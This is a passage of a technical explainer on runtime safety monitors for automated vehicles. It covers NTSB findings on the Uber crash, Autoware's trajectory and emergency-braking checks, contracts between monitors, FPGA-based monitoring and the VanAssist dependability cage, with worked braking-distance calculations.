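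#### What NTSB concluded

The NTSB concluded that switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing their capabilities removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads. It reached a similar conclusion about not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking could be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that the combination reduced safety.

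NTSB also concluded that the operator failed to detect the pedestrian in time because she had been visually distracted for a prolonged period. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its weak oversight of operators, contributed to the circumstances of the crash.

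Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system active and 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is probably optimistic.

#### Would removing the delay have been enough?

A rough calculation suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Even if the car had then braked immediately, under Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ on how fast deceleration could increase, it would have reached that point at 30 to 35 mph.

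Uber later raised this limit to 20 m/s³, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph. An enforcer's time budget must therefore account for how quickly braking can build up as well as when it begins.

Uber also stopped using action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay active, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing only at speeds up to 25 mph.

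### Checks built into current software

Autoware has several checks of its own, and an enforcer has to work with them. One of these, the *Trajectory Checker*, allows neighbouring points of a plan to be up to 100 metres apart by default. If the points are 0.1 second apart, a 100-metre gap means a speed of 1,000 m/s, so the check can detect a corrupted plan but not ordinary speeding.

Another check rejects a plan if the part near the car differs too much from the previous plan. If an enforcer runs before this check and changes the plan abruptly, the check may treat the repair as a fault. If the enforcer runs after it, no built-in trajectory check covers the repaired plan, so the system needs a separate check for errors the repair introduces.

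Autoware's *Control Validator* compares the path predicted from the controller's commands with the planned path. It also checks the car's heading and sideways jerk, and reports a warning or an error depending on the size of the problem. These checks can reveal a controller that isn't following a repaired plan.

Autoware's emergency braking module predicts the car's path, looks for obstacles in LiDAR points or predicted object data, and checks for a collision. It sends its stop signal through the diagnostic system, so another module has to turn it into braking. According to a reply to felixf4xu in *How to simulate the AEB function from autonomous_emergency_braking package*, the module is usually disabled by default.

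*Test Results of the Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) Module in Real Life* reports a trial at 10 km/h in which a real car hit the obstacle. With the default settings, the predicted path was so short that the car was already closer to the obstacle than the safe gap by the time the path reached it. The emergency stop also braked at only 2.5 m/s² by default. At that rate the car needs about 1.5 metres to stop, and a half-second delay adds another 1.4 metres. Integrators therefore have to test even a built-in check on their own vehicle.

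### Contracts between monitors

Several monitors can each work correctly alone and still fail together. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, address this by giving each component a contract. The contract states what the component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. Their main proof rule combines two contracts:

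```
component 1 guarantees q if p holds
component 2 guarantees p without conditions
so both together guarantee q
```

They applied this to a simulated rover that must never run out of power. The mission planner chooses destinations, and a separate component handles navigation. The planner must always ensure q, "the battery holds enough energy to return to the last charging station". This depends on p, "the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip, plus a known margin".

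Only the backup navigation controller can guarantee p, because it retraces the rover's recorded path, while the usual controller might take a longer route. Navigation must therefore switch to its backup at the same time as the planner decides to recharge. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and connect the two decision modules with a direct signal.

The planner turns back when the battery level is at or below the sum of four amounts:

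```
energy for one more planning period          2.03
energy to return from where that would end   2.03
energy to turn around                        1.52
energy used since the last station          varies
```

In the reported run, the rover turned back with 29.07 of 100 units of energy left in its battery and reached the station with 0.07. The researchers had set the error margin to zero, so using even 1% more energy on the way back would have drained the battery.

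Contracts also keep the analysis manageable, because engineers can work out each component's switching rule separately. With one global decision module, they would have to analyse 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for ten components with two controllers each.

However, the proofs assume that components take almost no time to run, that every component can read a new value instantly, and that the rover can stop instantly. None of these assumptions holds for a car in traffic, so a contract for a car also has to specify times.

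#### Two correct monitors in conflict

Suppose one monitor on a car controls emergency braking and another controls emergency steering. The tyres can provide at most 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. The braking monitor requests 7 m/s² to stop for an obstacle, and the steering monitor requests 6 m/s² sideways to avoid a cyclist. Each request is within the limit, but together they require √(7² + 6²) = 9.2 m/s², so the car would slide and both corrections could fail.

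A contract could divide the available grip:

| Monitor | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Sideways acceleration never exceeds 6 m/s² | Braking never exceeds 5 m/s² during emergency steering |
| Steering | Braking never exceeds 5 m/s² during emergency steering | Sideways acceleration never exceeds 6 m/s² |

The combined demand is then at most √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 m/s². Each monitor must keep its own limit whether or not the other does, because otherwise each guarantee would depend on the other and the proof would be circular.

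From 15 m/s, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop at 7 m/s² and 22.5 metres at 5 m/s². Under the contract, the braking monitor therefore has to intervene 6.4 metres earlier if emergency steering might be necessary during the stop.

The contract also needs a deadline for the signal that steering has begun to reach the braking monitor. If the signal takes 100 milliseconds, the car may brake at 7 m/s² while it is already swerving. The steering monitor could wait until the braking has eased, but the car would travel another 1.5 metres in the meantime.

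### Monitors on separate hardware

A monitor that runs on the same computer as the driving software competes with it for processing time, and a fault in that computer can stop both. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) put their monitors on a separate FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The monitors observed an emergency braking controller running on an ordinary microprocessor, while the car and its sensors were simulated.

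One monitor checked whether the sensor data was plausible, and a second checked whether the controller responded correctly to that data. Both were necessary because a controller can respond correctly to false data or incorrectly to accurate data.

The data monitor raised an alarm if the relative speed of the most important object ahead changed by more than 1 m/s in 0.1 seconds. In one test, the researchers falsified this speed twice. The controller compensated and the car avoided a collision, but the monitor still detected the false data.

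The rule could also cause false alarms. If a pedestrian steps out and replaces the vehicle ahead as the most important object, the relative speed can jump by much more than 1 m/s even though the data is correct. Ignoring the sensor in response to this alarm would be dangerous because the pedestrian has just stepped out.

### The dependability cage in VanAssist

The German project VanAssist developed an automated parcel van that could drive to meet its delivery worker. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes the van's safety system, which combines onboard monitors with a remote safety driver. The system is an earlier version of the cage that Aslam and colleagues later extended.

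One monitor calculates a zone around the van from its speed and steering angle and uses LiDAR to look for obstacles inside it. Another checks whether the camera images are sharp enough to use. If either finds a problem, the van makes an emergency stop.

The van's monitors or its remote driver can trigger an emergency stop, but only a human safety driver can release it. A similar rule would probably have kept the Cruise car from pulling over after its collision. But the stopped van may block the road until someone responds.

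The remote driver can also choose a limited mode, in which the van drives more slowly with a smaller safety zone. This could let it through a narrow street where the normal zone would keep stopping it. But the remote driver relaxes this safety limit based on camera and LiDAR data, so a poor connection or a blocked camera could affect the decision.

The researchers tested the system on a model car, then on a full-size vehicle called PLUTO at a test track. They drove PLUTO towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it stopped at least 1 metre away. With LiDAR noise filtered out, it completed several laps without an unnecessary emergency stop. They tested the camera monitor by hanging a cloth in front of the lens.

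These tests show that the parts can work together on a real vehicle, but Aniculaesei and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative. They did not run the full delivery scenario on the track, and they left moving obstacles and a larger set of situations to future work. The speeds were also low. Braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 2.6 metres to stop from 20 km/h but 18.75 metres from 15 m/s, not counting any delay.
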